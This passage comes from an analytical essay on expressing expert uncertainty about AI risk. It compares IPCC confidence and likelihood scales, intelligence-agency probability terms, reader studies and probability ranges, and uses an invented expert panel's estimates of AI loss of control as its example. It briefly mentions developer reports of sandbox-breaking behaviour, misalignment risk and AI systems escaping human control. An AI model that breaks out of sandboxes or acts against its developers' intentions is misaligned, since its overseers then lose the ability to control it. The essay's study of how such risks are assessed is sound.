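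Disagreement about what counts as good evidence is a harder problem for the grid. The 2011 article by Mastrandrea and colleagues explains that economists have no consensus on which past economic trends a model should reproduce, or on which regions and periods matter. A team therefore can't rate the evidence for an economic model without taking a side. An AI panel could face the same difficulty if one discipline treated laboratory tests of misbehaving AI systems as strong evidence about future loss of control and another considered them irrelevant. Rating the evidence as "limited" would then mean adopting one discipline's view.

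The disciplinary pattern continued in the IPCC's three special reports of 2018 and 2019. *Confident, likely, or both* (Janzwood, 2020) found that 71% of the likelihood terms in the report on 1.5°C of warming came from one chapter, which had 42% of the report's physical-science authors.

Janzwood also interviewed 14 people who had worked on the other two special reports, on land and on oceans and ice. Most used the grid as a conversion table from evidence and agreement to confidence. Two thought a confidence level also meant that the authors personally vouched for the finding. The team for one land chapter kept the separate ratings in the main text because they were more informative, and converted them to confidence levels for the summary.

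That practice removes signs of disagreement where they matter most. In the three Summaries for Policymakers, separate ratings of evidence and agreement made up at most 1.5% of the uncertainty terms. Low-certainty findings also became rarer closer to the summary. One author imagined governments asking, "if we have low confidence in this, why are you telling us about it?"

The evidence and agreement grid does not capture every disagreement. In the fourth assessment, IPCC authors left the possibility of rapid ice-sheet flow out of their assessment of sea-level rise and noted the exclusion. O'Reilly calls this a faint gesture towards a serious conflict, and points out that levees built for a middling projection are very different from those built for the worst one. *Characterizing uncertainty in expert assessments* (2011), which studied assessments of ozone depletion and the West Antarctic ice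 sheet, concluded that panels need better ways to represent internal conflicts of judgement.

Whole disciplines can be left out in the same way. O'Reilly argues that research tends not to produce key findings if it doesn't fit the scales, because the IPCC expects key findings to carry an uncertainty term. This affects anthropology and other interpretive social sciences, which study what events and institutions mean to people. A reader may then see high agreement partly because researchers who would have framed the question differently had no rating to contribute.

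Governments also negotiate the wording, since they approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line. At the 2021 meeting on the physical-science report, Saudi Arabia's delegation repeatedly questioned wording that did not use the official terms. It objected, for example, to "unequivocally" in a statement about human influence on the climate. The authors defended that statement as fact, and delegates settled on wording that named the atmosphere, ocean and land. An AI panel that answers to governments should expect similar bargaining over whether experts' agreement is "medium" or "low".

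### A survey of IPCC authors

Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (*Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, 2022) tested how experts from different disciplines apply the guidance. In 2018 they emailed people working on the sixth assessment and its special reports, and 346 opened the survey. Respondents could skip questions, and 47% did not state a discipline. The others could choose more than one, and they included 74 earth scientists, 62 social scientists, 49 physical scientists, 33 engineers and 32 life scientists.

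The survey first asked how well the experts knew the guidance on confidence and how often they followed it:

| Discipline | Familiar or very familiar | Follow it always or very frequently |
|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences | 87% | 81% |
| Earth sciences | 73% | 69% |
| Life sciences | 66% | 52% |
| Social sciences | 64% | 53% |
| Engineering | 64% | 50% |

The physical scientists' percentages come from only 16 people, so the size of their lead is very uncertain. Experts from all disciplines gave the guidance similar ratings for clarity and usefulness. Those who followed it less often may have found it harder to apply to their subjects.

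The experts then saw seven of the nine combinations of evidence and agreement. For each, they chose a confidence level or said that they would not use one:

| Evidence | Agreement | Experts who declined to give a level |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | High | 3% |
| Medium | Medium | 4% |
| Robust | Medium | 6% |
| Medium | High | 6% |
| Low | High | 12% |
| Low | Low | 12% |
| Robust | Low | 14% |

When evidence and agreement were both rated low, 88% of the experts who answered still gave a confidence level, although the guidance tells authors to publish only the two ratings. Most authors therefore seem ready to break the rule that would best keep a disagreement from being hidden in a single confidence level. The abstract question may exaggerate the problem, since authors working on a real assessment have colleagues and reviewers to correct them.

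Experts' confidence also depended slightly more on the evidence than on the agreement. Kause and colleagues suggest this may be because the guidance explains in more detail how to judge evidence than how to judge agreement. If AI panels behaved similarly, deep disagreement would lower their stated confidence less than a lack of evidence would. Better evidence raised engineers' confidence slightly more than earth scientists', so an author's discipline can affect the confidence level readers see.

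In written comments, some experts rejected merging the evidence and agreement ratings. One used only the separate ratings and did not believe they could be "squashed into a single confidence statement". Another thought that social scientists often need to set out different perspectives instead of stating a degree of certainty, and asked, "What is the likelihood that mainstream neoclassic economics is right about things?" That question is hard to answer with the grid because schools of economics may agree on most of the data but start from different assumptions about behaviour.

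### Thin evidence and divided experts

The separate ratings distinguish two situations that call for different responses. If there is only one small study on a question and every expert accepts it, the rating is "limited evidence, high agreement", which most of Janzwood's interviewees would have converted to "medium confidence". If there are dozens of good studies but two groups of experts draw opposite conclusions from them, the rating is "robust evidence, low agreement", which a team could reasonably call "medium confidence" too.

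A minister who reads "medium confidence" can't tell whether the evidence is limited or the experts disagree, and so can't tell whether to fund more research or question each side. An unexplained range of 5–30% leaves out much the same information.

The best argument for merging is that a single word is easier to use than two ratings. A busy reader who has to make a decision may not know whether "limited evidence, high agreement" is better or worse than "medium evidence, medium agreement", and the authors are better placed to weigh the two ratings. But a panel could publish both the merged level and the ratings, as in "medium confidence (robust evidence, low agreement)", which adds only four words.

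### Confidence and likelihood together

IPCC reports sometimes attach a confidence level to a likelihood term, and the meaning of the combination is not obvious. For example, the fifth assessment gave high confidence to the finding that climate sensitivity, the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, is "likely" (at least 66%) between 1.5 and 4.5°C. It gave medium confidence to the finding that sensitivity is "very unlikely" (at most 10%) to exceed 6°C.

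These findings are confusing together. If there is at least a 66% chance that sensitivity lies between 1.5 and 4.5°C, there is at most a 34% chance that it exceeds 6°C. This follows from the high-confidence finding, so it should also have high confidence. Yet the statement about sensitivity above 6°C has only medium confidence.

The IPCC authors surveyed by Kause and colleagues did not keep the confidence and likelihood scales separate either. When asked what range of probabilities "likely" meant, 50% gave a range inside the official band if the term came with high confidence, but only 18% did if it came with medium confidence. For "very unlikely", the share fell from 42% to 20%. Their ranges were also wider and closer to 50% with medium confidence. Many apparently treated lower confidence as a reason to change the probability, although the guidance gives "likely" the same meaning in both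 cases.

Casey Helgeson, Richard Bradley and Brian Hill proposed a fix in 2018 that attaches confidence to a statement about probability rather than to the event itself. Authors would sort a set of probability estimates into tiers by plausibility. The most plausible tier alone would give a narrow range with lower confidence, and adding further tiers would widen the range and raise the confidence.

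For example, suppose a team has five estimates of the probability that a cyberattack will cut off a country's electricity within ten years. It considers 4% and 8% the most plausible, and puts 2%, 15% and 25% in a second tier. If the top tier corresponds to medium confidence and both tiers together to high confidence, the team would report:

- 4–8% with medium confidence
- 2–25% with high confidence

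These statements don't conflict, because the team is surer of the wider range. The same reasoning resolves the puzzle about climate sensitivity. Authors can have medium confidence that the chance of exceeding 6°C is at most 10%, and high confidence that it is at most about a third. Decision-makers could use the narrow range when a mistake would do little harm and the wide one when it would be disastrous.

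*The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, a philosophical reply to the proposal, objects that IPCC authors don't have suitable estimates to sort. Most published probability curves for climate sensitivity use only part of the evidence, so no curve represents what anyone should believe given all of it. The reply adds that nobody has found a principled way to rank the curves. It also points out that a team could raise its confidence just by widening a range, without learning anything new, which fits badly with the idea that confidence measures the weight of evidence.

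The first objection matters less for a panel of experts, since each member can consider everything they know before giving an estimate. It comes back if the disciplines have read different literatures. The problem of ranking is worse, as hazard A (loss of control) in the invented panel shows:

| Estimates in the top tier | Medium confidence | High confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Discipline X only | 10–40% | 0.01–40% |
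| Discipline Y only | 0.01–0.5% | 0.01–40% |
| Both disciplines | 0.01–40% | 0.01–40% |

Whoever sorts the estimates has to decide which discipline's estimates are more plausible, which is what the panel disagrees about. The high-confidence range avoids that choice, but it would be the same if ten experts had each answered "somewhere between 0.01% and 40%". The proposal clarifies how the two scales relate but doesn't show whether the experts disagree.

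In 2017, Katharine Mach and colleagues suggested a simpler reform that would replace confidence levels with five levels of "scientific understanding". This would leave authors with fewer scales to mix up, but it would still combine evidence and agreement in one term.

### Two AI findings on the grid

An AI panel that adopted the 2010 guidance might rate two findings like this:

| Finding | Evidence | Agreement | Published rating |
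|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers use AI to help carry out cyberattacks | Robust | High | High confidence |
| AI systems will escape human control and cause a catastrophe within ten years | Limited | Low | Limited evidence, low agreement |

The first finding fits the scale well. Investigators can document actual attacks, and experts from different disciplines can examine the same cases. A reader correctly learns that the finding is well supported and that experts have no important disagreement about it. The panel could leave out the rating, since the guidance lets authors state overwhelmingly supported findings as facts. A reader would still need other information to judge how common or harmful the attacks are.

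Nobody has observed the event in the second finding, so the evidence consists of theory, tests of existing systems and expert judgement. If the ten invented experts represent the wider field, agreement is clearly low. The published rating shows that experts disagree, but not that one discipline's estimates are all at least 10% while the other's are all at most 0.5%, or whether the dispute is about facts or values.

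"Low confidence" would be worse, because a reader could wrongly conclude that all ten experts are unsure, or that they all consider a catastrophe improbable. Each expert gave a definite figure, and half put the probability at 10% or more.

The rating also depends heavily on how the panel words the finding. All ten experts would accept that the probability of catastrophic loss of control is below 50%, because their highest estimate is 40%, and that it is above 0.001%. But they would split five to five over whether it is above 1%. A panel that wants to report high agreement can therefore do so by rewording the finding, without any expert changing their mind. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn authors not to make findings so general that they lose their meaning, but a chair under pressure to show unity might not notice that a finding has become too general.

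The guidance also advises authors to rate causes and effects separately, which can help show where experts disagree. A panel could ask how likely AI systems are to escape human control, and then how likely a catastrophe would be if they did. Experts might agree about the second question and disagree only about the first. The invented panel asked for a single combined probability, so its organisers would have to go back to the experts to learn where they disagreed.

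Nothing in the guidance prevents a panel from moving the most important part of the traceable account into the summary. For hazard A, it could write:

"Evidence is limited and agreement is low. Five experts from discipline X estimate a probability of 10–40%, and five from discipline Y estimate 0.5% or less. The two groups disagree mainly about whether tests of current AI systems predict how future systems will behave."

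The panel and the reason in the last sentence are invented, but a real panel could collect such reasons along with its estimates. A minister who reads the statement learns how wide the split is and which disciplines are on each side, and gets a factual question to investigate. Most of this information comes from the numbers and the explanation rather than the official terms, which make up only the first four words.

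## Likelihood terms: words tied to bands of probability

A minister who reads "high confidence" learns that a finding has strong support, but not how probable a disaster is. The IPCC has a separate set of words for probability. The guidance by Mastrandrea and colleagues defines seven likelihood terms:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
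| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors can also use "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%). The boundaries are "fuzzy", so a team doesn't have to argue over whether a chance is 65% or 67%. The probability can come from observations, models or views elicited from experts, so an AI panel could use the same terms.

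The bands are nested, so an event with a probability of 0.5% counts as "unlikely", "very unlikely" and "exceptionally unlikely". Nesting is useful when authors know only an upper or lower limit. A team that is sure the probability is below a third but doesn't know how far below can truthfully write "unlikely". But many readers will assume the team would have written "very unlikely" if it could, and will take "unlikely" to mean 10–33%.

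"About as likely as not" is a definite claim that the probability is between a third and two-thirds. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to use it for a lack of knowledge, which calls for the separate ratings of evidence and agreement. The term can also obscure disagreement. If five experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 5% and five put it at 95%, the mean is 50%, and a panel that published "about as likely as not" would be stating a view that none of its members holds.

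The guidance recommends a full probability distribution or a numerical range, such as 90–95%, over likelihood terms when authors have enough information to give one.

### Scales in intelligence work

Intelligence agencies had this problem decades before the IPCC existed. In March 1951, an American intelligence estimate concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent, who sat on the board behind the estimate, recalls that the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant about 65% and was surprised to learn that the policy staff had assumed something much lower. He then asked the other board members, who had all approved the same sentence. Their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

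The vague wording had hidden the board's disagreement even from its own members. An agreed scale would probably have exposed it during drafting, since a member who put the probability at 20% couldn't sign a sentence that meant 80%. Readers might still not have learned of the disagreement, because the board could have settled on a term in the middle.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, first tried to attach odds to 11 phrases. They gave up because the evidence could not support such fine distinctions, and readers would not have inferred them from the words. Their second version had five steps, from "almost certainly not" (about 7%, give or take 5 points) to "almost certain" (about 93%, give or take 6). Kent reserved "possible" for important events that analysts could not put odds on.

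Kent calls opponents of the scale "poets". They thought that writing about human affairs could convey only a general sense of likelihood and that fixed definitions gave language a false precision. Kent disagreed, but admitted that many readers were poets too and might miss the intended meaning however carefully an analyst chose the words. At around the same time, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reported a survey of analysts and policy staff, which found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents but much disagreement about other terms.

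Official scales came later. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, sets seven bands between 1% and 99%. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out the "probability yardstick", which also has seven bands. The same or similar words mean different things on each scale:

| Term | IPCC | Kent | US | UK |
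|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very or highly likely | 90–100% | 87–99% | 80–95% | 80–90% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 63–87% | 55–80% | 55–75% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–40% | 20–45% | 25–35% |
| Very or highly unlikely | 0–10% | No separate term | 5–20% | 10–20% |
| Lowest term on the scale | 0–1% | 2–12% | 1–5% | Above 0 to 5% |

In an IPCC report, "unlikely" includes an event with a 5% chance, while in a British intelligence report the word implies a chance of at least about 25%. An AI panel with members from both climate science and intelligence would need to print its scale prominently, because some of its readers will already know a different one.

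The British bands are approximate and have gaps between them, so no term covers 7%, 38% or exactly 50%. The gaps keep neighbouring terms distinct, but they force analysts to move some estimates up or down. The UK government uses words because most intelligence judgements aren't based on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look too precise.

The American directive has two rules that the IPCC lacks. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, which avoids the combinations that confused IPCC authors. They should also tell the people they advise about significant differences in judgement, such as those between two agencies. This second rule exposes disagreement better than any choice of bands. It is unclear how closely analysts follow the directive. A former analyst complains in an opinion article for The Cipher Brief that very few of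 the thousands of assessments they wrote or edited used its scale.

### AI cyberattacks on the British yardstick

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, applies the yardstick to an AI hazard. It first assessed the effect of AI on cyber threats in January 2024, when the NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks over two years. NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, covers a wider spread of probabilities:

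| Judgement | Term | Band |
|---|---|---|
| AI will keep making parts of cyber intrusion more effective and efficient | Almost certainly | 95% to just under 100% |
| Criminal use of AI will increase by 2027 | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, if defences lag or stay the same | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Someone will develop fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks by 2027 | Unlikely | 25–35% |
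| Everyone will have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |

NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026) extends the forecast to 2028. The agency's annual review, also published in November 2026, says China, Russia and other states are "highly likely" to routinely use AI in cyber operations for geopolitical ends by 2028, as quoted by Constantin (2026) in *NCSC annual review*. On the yardstick, that is a probability of about 80–90%. According to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, the review gives the same rating to a ransomware attack using AI-powered malware on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028.

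These forecasts are much more informative than a position on a ranked list. A hospital or power company learns roughly how probable an event is and by when, and can compare that with the cost of preparing. Outsiders can also check the agency's calibration, because eight or nine of every ten events it calls "highly likely" should happen. This check only works if people can agree afterwards on what happened. A ransomware attack on infrastructure is fairly easy to recognise, but investigators may struggle to prove that AI powered the malware. "Routinely" is harder to judge, since two analysts could disagree about whether the same attacks in 2028 made the forecast true.

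The word is often dropped before the forecast reaches the public. The headline of the agency's own press release, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), describes the UK as "facing" AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) presents the forecast as a certainty in its headline and uses "likely to face" in its summary. "Likely" means 55–75% on the yardstick, so a reader who looked it up would get the wrong band.

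Some uses of the yardstick look odd when read literally. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a page of the annual review, describes AI as "unlikely" to fundamentally change the goals of hostile actors. If that is a formal judgement, the agency sees a 25–35% chance that AI will fundamentally change those goals, which would be a striking claim. The writer may have meant only that it probably won't. Kent had to remind readers in the 1960s that "unlikely" left about a one-in-four chance of the event happening.

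The May 2025 assessment gives each judgement a single term, mentions no dissent among analysts and attaches no confidence ratings, although the British system provides for them. A single term can hide disagreement. Cybersecurity specialists in government and industry may well agree that criminals will use more AI, but if half of them had put the chance of fully automated attacks at 5% and the other half at 55%, "unlikely" would have been a natural compromise.

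### "Low" risk with no band

AI developers also publish risk assessments, often in ordinary words. The American company Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Mythos as the version for approved organisations, without the public version's strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, also published in November 2026, reported that Anthropic rated the model's risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as "low".

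Without a probability band, nobody outside the company can tell whether "low" means one chance in 20 or one in 20,000. Risk also includes severity, so a "low" risk could be a fairly likely event that does modest damage or a very unlikely catastrophe.

In its September *System Card* (2026) for the previous version of Mythos, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (an AI system acting against its developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low". The summary announcing the change gives no probability for either term and attributes the change to increased uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic may have thought catastrophe had become more probable, or it may have become less sure of the same estimate. On the IPCC's scales, the first would be a change in likelihood and the second a change in confidence, and a regulator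 might respond to them differently.

Undefined words are also hard to combine. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that undetected severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". It supports this with four narrower claims, two of which use "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Whether these claims together justify "very unlikely" depends on how much they overlap. For example, a reader might start at 50% and think each claim alone would lower the probability of such misalignment to 25%. If the claims are independent, together they lower it to about 1.2%. If they all rest on the same evidence, it stays at 25%. Readers can't do this calculation for the actual report from its words alone.

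The research organisation METR reviewed part of an earlier Anthropic report, which had rated the risk of catastrophe from AI automating research and development as "very low". METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this rating. The two organisations disagreed about the quality of the argument but might have given similar probabilities. If both had published a figure or a band, outsiders could have compared them.

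A developer that says it has no data from which to calculate a probability of catastrophe, and that a number would mislead people, could still publish probability bands for its words. British intelligence analysts do this, though they avoid numbers for much the same reason. A developer that considers even a wide band impossible could follow Kent and announce that it cannot give odds.

### How readers interpret the terms

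A published scale helps only if readers understand its words as intended. David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por tested this in 2009 with 223 volunteers, who read sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and estimated the probability each conveyed. One group saw only the sentences. A second group could also consult the IPCC's table of terms and bands. The rest saw numbers printed beside the words, giving either the IPCC's wide bands or narrower ones.

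Readers interpreted the terms as much less extreme than the IPCC intended. They tended to take "very likely" to mean well under 90%, and "very unlikely" to mean well over 10%. Giving them the table that defines the terms did not fix this, but printing the numbers in the sentence brought their answers closer to the official bands. Readers' views on climate change also affected their estimates, so believers and sceptics interpreted the same word differently.

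This experiment used only a small group of English speakers in one country, so Budescu, Por, Broomell and Michael Smithson ran a larger study with colleagues around the world, published in 2014. It covered 25 samples in 24 countries, with 17 languages and more than 10,000 people. Participants read IPCC sentences containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". Half of the design repeated the table condition, and the other half put the numerical band in the sentence.

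Almost everywhere, readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than intended, and numbers in the text made their answers more accurate and helped them tell the terms apart. Even with the numbers, many answers fell outside the official bands.

Both studies tested members of the public on climate statements, and a civil servant who reads risk assessments every week might do better. The bias would still be awkward for an AI panel, because most catastrophe estimates are at the low end of the scale, where reading a term as closer to 50% makes the danger seem larger. A reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 25% assumes a probability at least two and a half times what the panel intended. Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that readers may adjust the meaning of a term to the size of the consequences, so "unlikely" could suggest one probability for a minor power cut and another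 for a million deaths.

Printing the probability band beside the word takes almost no effort, and strong evidence supports doing so. If the NCSC had written "highly likely (80–90%)" in its warning, journalists reporting it would also have had a figure to copy.

### What rounding into bands costs

Even a reader who fully understands the scale gets less information than the expert had. In 2018, Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues measured this loss using 888,328 forecasts from a tournament in which people put numerical probabilities on political and economic events around the world. They rounded the forecasts to fit limited sets of verbal categories, including those recommended to American intelligence analysts, and compared the accuracy of the rounded forecasts with that of the originals.

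Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate. The result did not depend on extreme probabilities, short time horizons or a particular scoring method. The best forecasters lost the most accuracy, as one would expect if their finer distinctions reflected more knowledge. This is good evidence that numerical probabilities in world politics are not just false precision.

The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, shows how the loss arises. In its simplest form, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is *p* and the forecaster states *r*, the average penalty for misstating it is (*p* − *r*)². Two examples use the midpoints of the American bands:

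| True probability | Stated after rounding | Average penalty | Error as a ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 12.5% ("very unlikely") | 0.0042 | About 2 times too high |
| 0.1% | 3% ("almost no chance") | 0.0008 | 30 times too high |

The second error has a much smaller penalty, but it could matter far more. A government deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe cares about the ratio, because expected harm is proportional to probability. A test based on Brier scores can therefore greatly understate how much rounding matters for rare disasters. Friedman and colleagues could also check the tournament's forecasts against outcomes, which nobody can do for an AI catastrophe. Their study shows that people can make useful fine distinctions about political events, but not whether AI experts can do the same for events without precedent.

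### Hazard A on three scales

The invented panel's estimates for hazard A, loss of control, lead to different words depending on the scale and the pooling rule:

| Estimate for hazard A | IPCC | US | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (11.6%) | Unlikely | Very unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| Median (5.25%) | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | In the gap above "remote chance" |
| Geometric mean of odds (1.5%) | Very unlikely | Almost no chance | Remote chance |
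| Discipline X (10–40%) | Very unlikely to about as likely as not | Very unlikely to unlikely | Highly unlikely to realistic possibility |
| Discipline Y (0.01–0.5%) | Exceptionally unlikely | No term, because the scale starts at 1% | Remote chance |

On the IPCC scale, the ten experts' estimates run from "exceptionally unlikely" to "about as likely as not". Any single term for the whole panel would omit that spread. "Very unlikely" would be especially misleading because it is also the correct term for hazard B, a cyberattack on infrastructure, about which the experts broadly agree.

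Nesting can make the panel look united. Nine of the ten estimates for hazard A lie between 0% and 33%, so a chair could accurately announce that nine out of ten experts consider catastrophic loss of control "unlikely", even though one of those nine put it at 30% and another at 0.01%. This can't happen with the British bands, because none of them contains more than five of the ten estimates.

### The bottom of the scale

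The IPCC's lowest band, "exceptionally unlikely", covers every probability from 0% to 1%. That may be precise enough for an ordinary hazard. But for an event that would kill a million people, a probability of 1% means 10,000 expected deaths and a probability of 0.001% means 10, yet both get the same term. The estimates from discipline Y also all get this term, though they differ by a factor of 50.

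The British yardstick is coarser still, as its lowest band, "remote chance", reaches 5%, and the government uses it for more than intelligence reports. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* explains that the national risk register uses the yardstick to score the likelihood of malicious risks such as cyberattacks, which officials then plot on the same matrix as accidents and natural hazards. A document on the national risk assessment, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), describes setting risks aside for later review if their worst-case scenario has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring over one to two years. "Remote chance" covers probabilities on both sides of that cut-off, so the term alone can't show whether a risk belongs on the register.

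Three more steps, each covering a factor of ten, would extend the IPCC scale down to 0.001%, but they would need names, and the existing names are already confusing. Hardly anyone could guess from the words that "extremely unlikely" goes up to 5% and "exceptionally unlikely" stops at 1%. Kent abandoned 11 steps for this kind of reason, and the former analyst in The Cipher Brief considers even the current American scale too fine for forecasts of human behaviour.

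Plain numbers avoid the naming problem, and the results of both the reader experiments and the tournament support using them. They also let an expert distinguish 0.5% from 0.01%, though the expert may not have good grounds for doing so. But small percentages are easy to get wrong. The British document gives 1 in 100,000 as "0.00001 %" when it should be 0.001%. The printed figure is too small by a factor of 100, which is larger than the whole spread of estimates within discipline Y.

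Numbers also don't show disagreement by themselves. "11.6%" is more precise than "unlikely", but a minister who reads it still doesn't know that half the panel put the probability at 0.5% or less. Words would show the split better if the panel gave each discipline its own term. With medians included, the panel could report that discipline X considers a catastrophe "unlikely" (20%) and discipline Y considers it "exceptionally unlikely" (0.1%). The medians are necessary because anything "exceptionally unlikely" on the IPCC's nested scale is also "unlikely", so a reader who knew the scale could otherwise take the two statements as compatible.

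## Probability ranges and what their ends mean

A panel can publish a range such as "5–30%" instead of a single figure or a word. Researchers use such ranges to mean at least four different things, though any of them can look like an admission of how much the experts don't know. A reader who confuses these meanings can badly misjudge how much the experts agree.

### Four things that look the same

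| What the range describes | What "5–30%" would mean | What would narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| One expert's interval for a quantity | An economist is 90% sure that AI-assisted attacks will hit between 5% and 30% of power companies this decade | Better data on attacks |
| One expert's imprecise probability | A security researcher will not commit to any single probability of a catastrophe between 5% and 30% | Evidence that lets the researcher be more precise |
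| The spread between experts | The lowest estimate on the panel is 5% and the highest is 30% | Experts changing their minds |
| A sampling interval around the panel's mean | The average opinion of similar experts is probably between 5% and 30% | Asking more experts |

An interval for a quantity is meant to contain that quantity's true value. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Better accounting could in principle show whether the true cost lies inside that interval. Readers need the "90%" to interpret the interval, because the same people could give a much narrower one if they only had to be 50% sure.

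An imprecise probability has no such target, and its ends are usually defined with bets. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if a cyberattack causes a catastrophe within ten years. An expert whose probability is exactly 10% would buy the ticket for anything under $10 and sell it for anything over $10. An expert whose probability is 5–30% would buy it for less than $5, sell it for more than $30 and do neither at prices in between.

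That refusal makes the probability imprecise. Someone who thought 5% and 30% were equally good estimates could average them and trade at $17.50. The range is for experts who see no grounds for weighting the values inside it. Critics reply that people have to act anyway and their choices will often imply a single figure. Defenders answer that an expert who gave a single figure would be claiming knowledge they don't have. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about how to build uncertainty from lack of knowledge into a probability.

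These ranges also depend on how the panel defines the event. If one conversation in a million with a chatbot causes harm, the probability of harm is tiny for a single conversation but almost 100% across ten million.

### An interval around the average opinion

Saeri and colleagues' panel put the probability of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5% on average, with a 95% interval of 16.9–26.4%. The interval describes the uncertainty in that average, not the spread of the members' opinions. The researchers calculated it by bootstrapping, in which a computer repeatedly draws a new panel at random from the real answers, with repeats allowed, and takes its mean. The middle 95% of these means form the interval.

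The experts' answers must have been spread much more widely than the published interval. About 120 experts rated this risk, so an interval 9.5 points wide implies a standard deviation (a measure of typical distance from the mean) of roughly 27 points. Probabilities can't be negative, so no answer can be more than 21.5 points below the mean. For the standard deviation to be that large, some experts must have answered about 48% or more, far above the top of the interval.

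Adding more experts would narrow the interval without reducing their disagreement. With four times as many experts and the same mix of opinions, it would run from about 19% to 24%.

### What the invented panel's range leaves out

The invented panel could publish any of these ranges for hazard A, loss of control:

| Range for hazard A | Figures |
|---|---|
| Lowest to highest estimate | 0.01–40% |
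| Middle half of the estimates | 0.1–20% |
| Bootstrapped 95% interval for the mean | About 4–21% |
| Discipline X, lowest to highest | 10–40% |
| Discipline Y, lowest to highest | 0.01–0.5% |

The interval for the mean is the most misleading, because only three of the ten estimates fall inside it and all three come from discipline X.

The full spread, 0.01–40%, does include every expert's estimate, but its top is 4,000 times its bottom, and a policymaker can do little with it alone. It shows that no expert considers a catastrophe impossible or more likely than not. It doesn't show where the other eight estimates lie, so a panel with nine experts at 40% and one at 0.01% would publish the same range. The lowest and highest estimates set the ends, so a new member can only widen the spread or leave it unchanged. A larger panel will therefore tend to look more uncertain if it publishes the spread,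 but less uncertain if it publishes an interval for the mean.

A panel can avoid most of this confusion by labeling the range, for example "0.01–40% (lowest and highest of ten estimates)". Giving each discipline its own range is better still, because readers can then see the gap between 0.5% and 10%.

### What readers imagine inside a range

In *At Home on the Range?* (2015), Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory showed participants a range and asked how likelihood was spread across it. Participants chose between three options: every value equally likely, values near the middle more likely, or values near the ends more likely. According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, participants without further clues divided fairly evenly between the first two, and only a small percentage chose the third. The answers were similar whether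 the range described a quantity or a probability.

Hazard A's estimates form two groups with nothing between them, so the shape closest to the truth is one that few readers imagine, with more weight at the ends. Adding a best estimate and a confidence level made readers less likely to imagine either that shape or a flat one. This helps when experts broadly agree on a central value, but when a panel is split, it would lead readers towards a middle value that no expert believes in.

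People who are good with numbers don't reliably interpret a range the same way. Dieckmann and colleagues found that more numerate people were especially likely to think values near the middle were the most probable. But *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* found that highly numerate participants, though more accurate overall, were more prone to assume that all values in the range were nearly equally likely.

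Some readers take one end of a range as the true value. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes an early experiment by Johnson and Slovic on a chemical in drinking water. The message gave the most likely cancer risk as 1 in a million and the possible range as zero to 10 in a million. About half the participants thought the highest number was the correct one. If the public read AI forecasts in the same way, many people would take "0.01–40%" to mean 40%.

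Readers' politics also affect how they interpret a range. *Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues, 2017) found in two studies that people's motivations affected the shape of the distribution they imagined. The European guidance reports that this effect remained after the researchers controlled for numeracy and reasoning ability. Showing people a graph of the correct distribution weakened the effect and in one case may have removed it. Given "0.01–40%", a minister who wants faster AI development could therefore assume the probability is near the low end, while an opponent assumes it is near the high end.

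### Wide ranges, certainty and trust

A range is at least as likely to contain the truth as any narrower range inside it, but many people see the wider one as less certain. Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues tested this in six experiments, published in 2019 as *Climate scientists' wide prediction intervals are more likely but perceived to be less certain*. In five of them, 923 students and online workers from Britain, Norway and the United States compared forecasts from two invented teams of climate scientists, such as warming of 1.1–6.4°C from one team and 2.2–5.4°C from the other.

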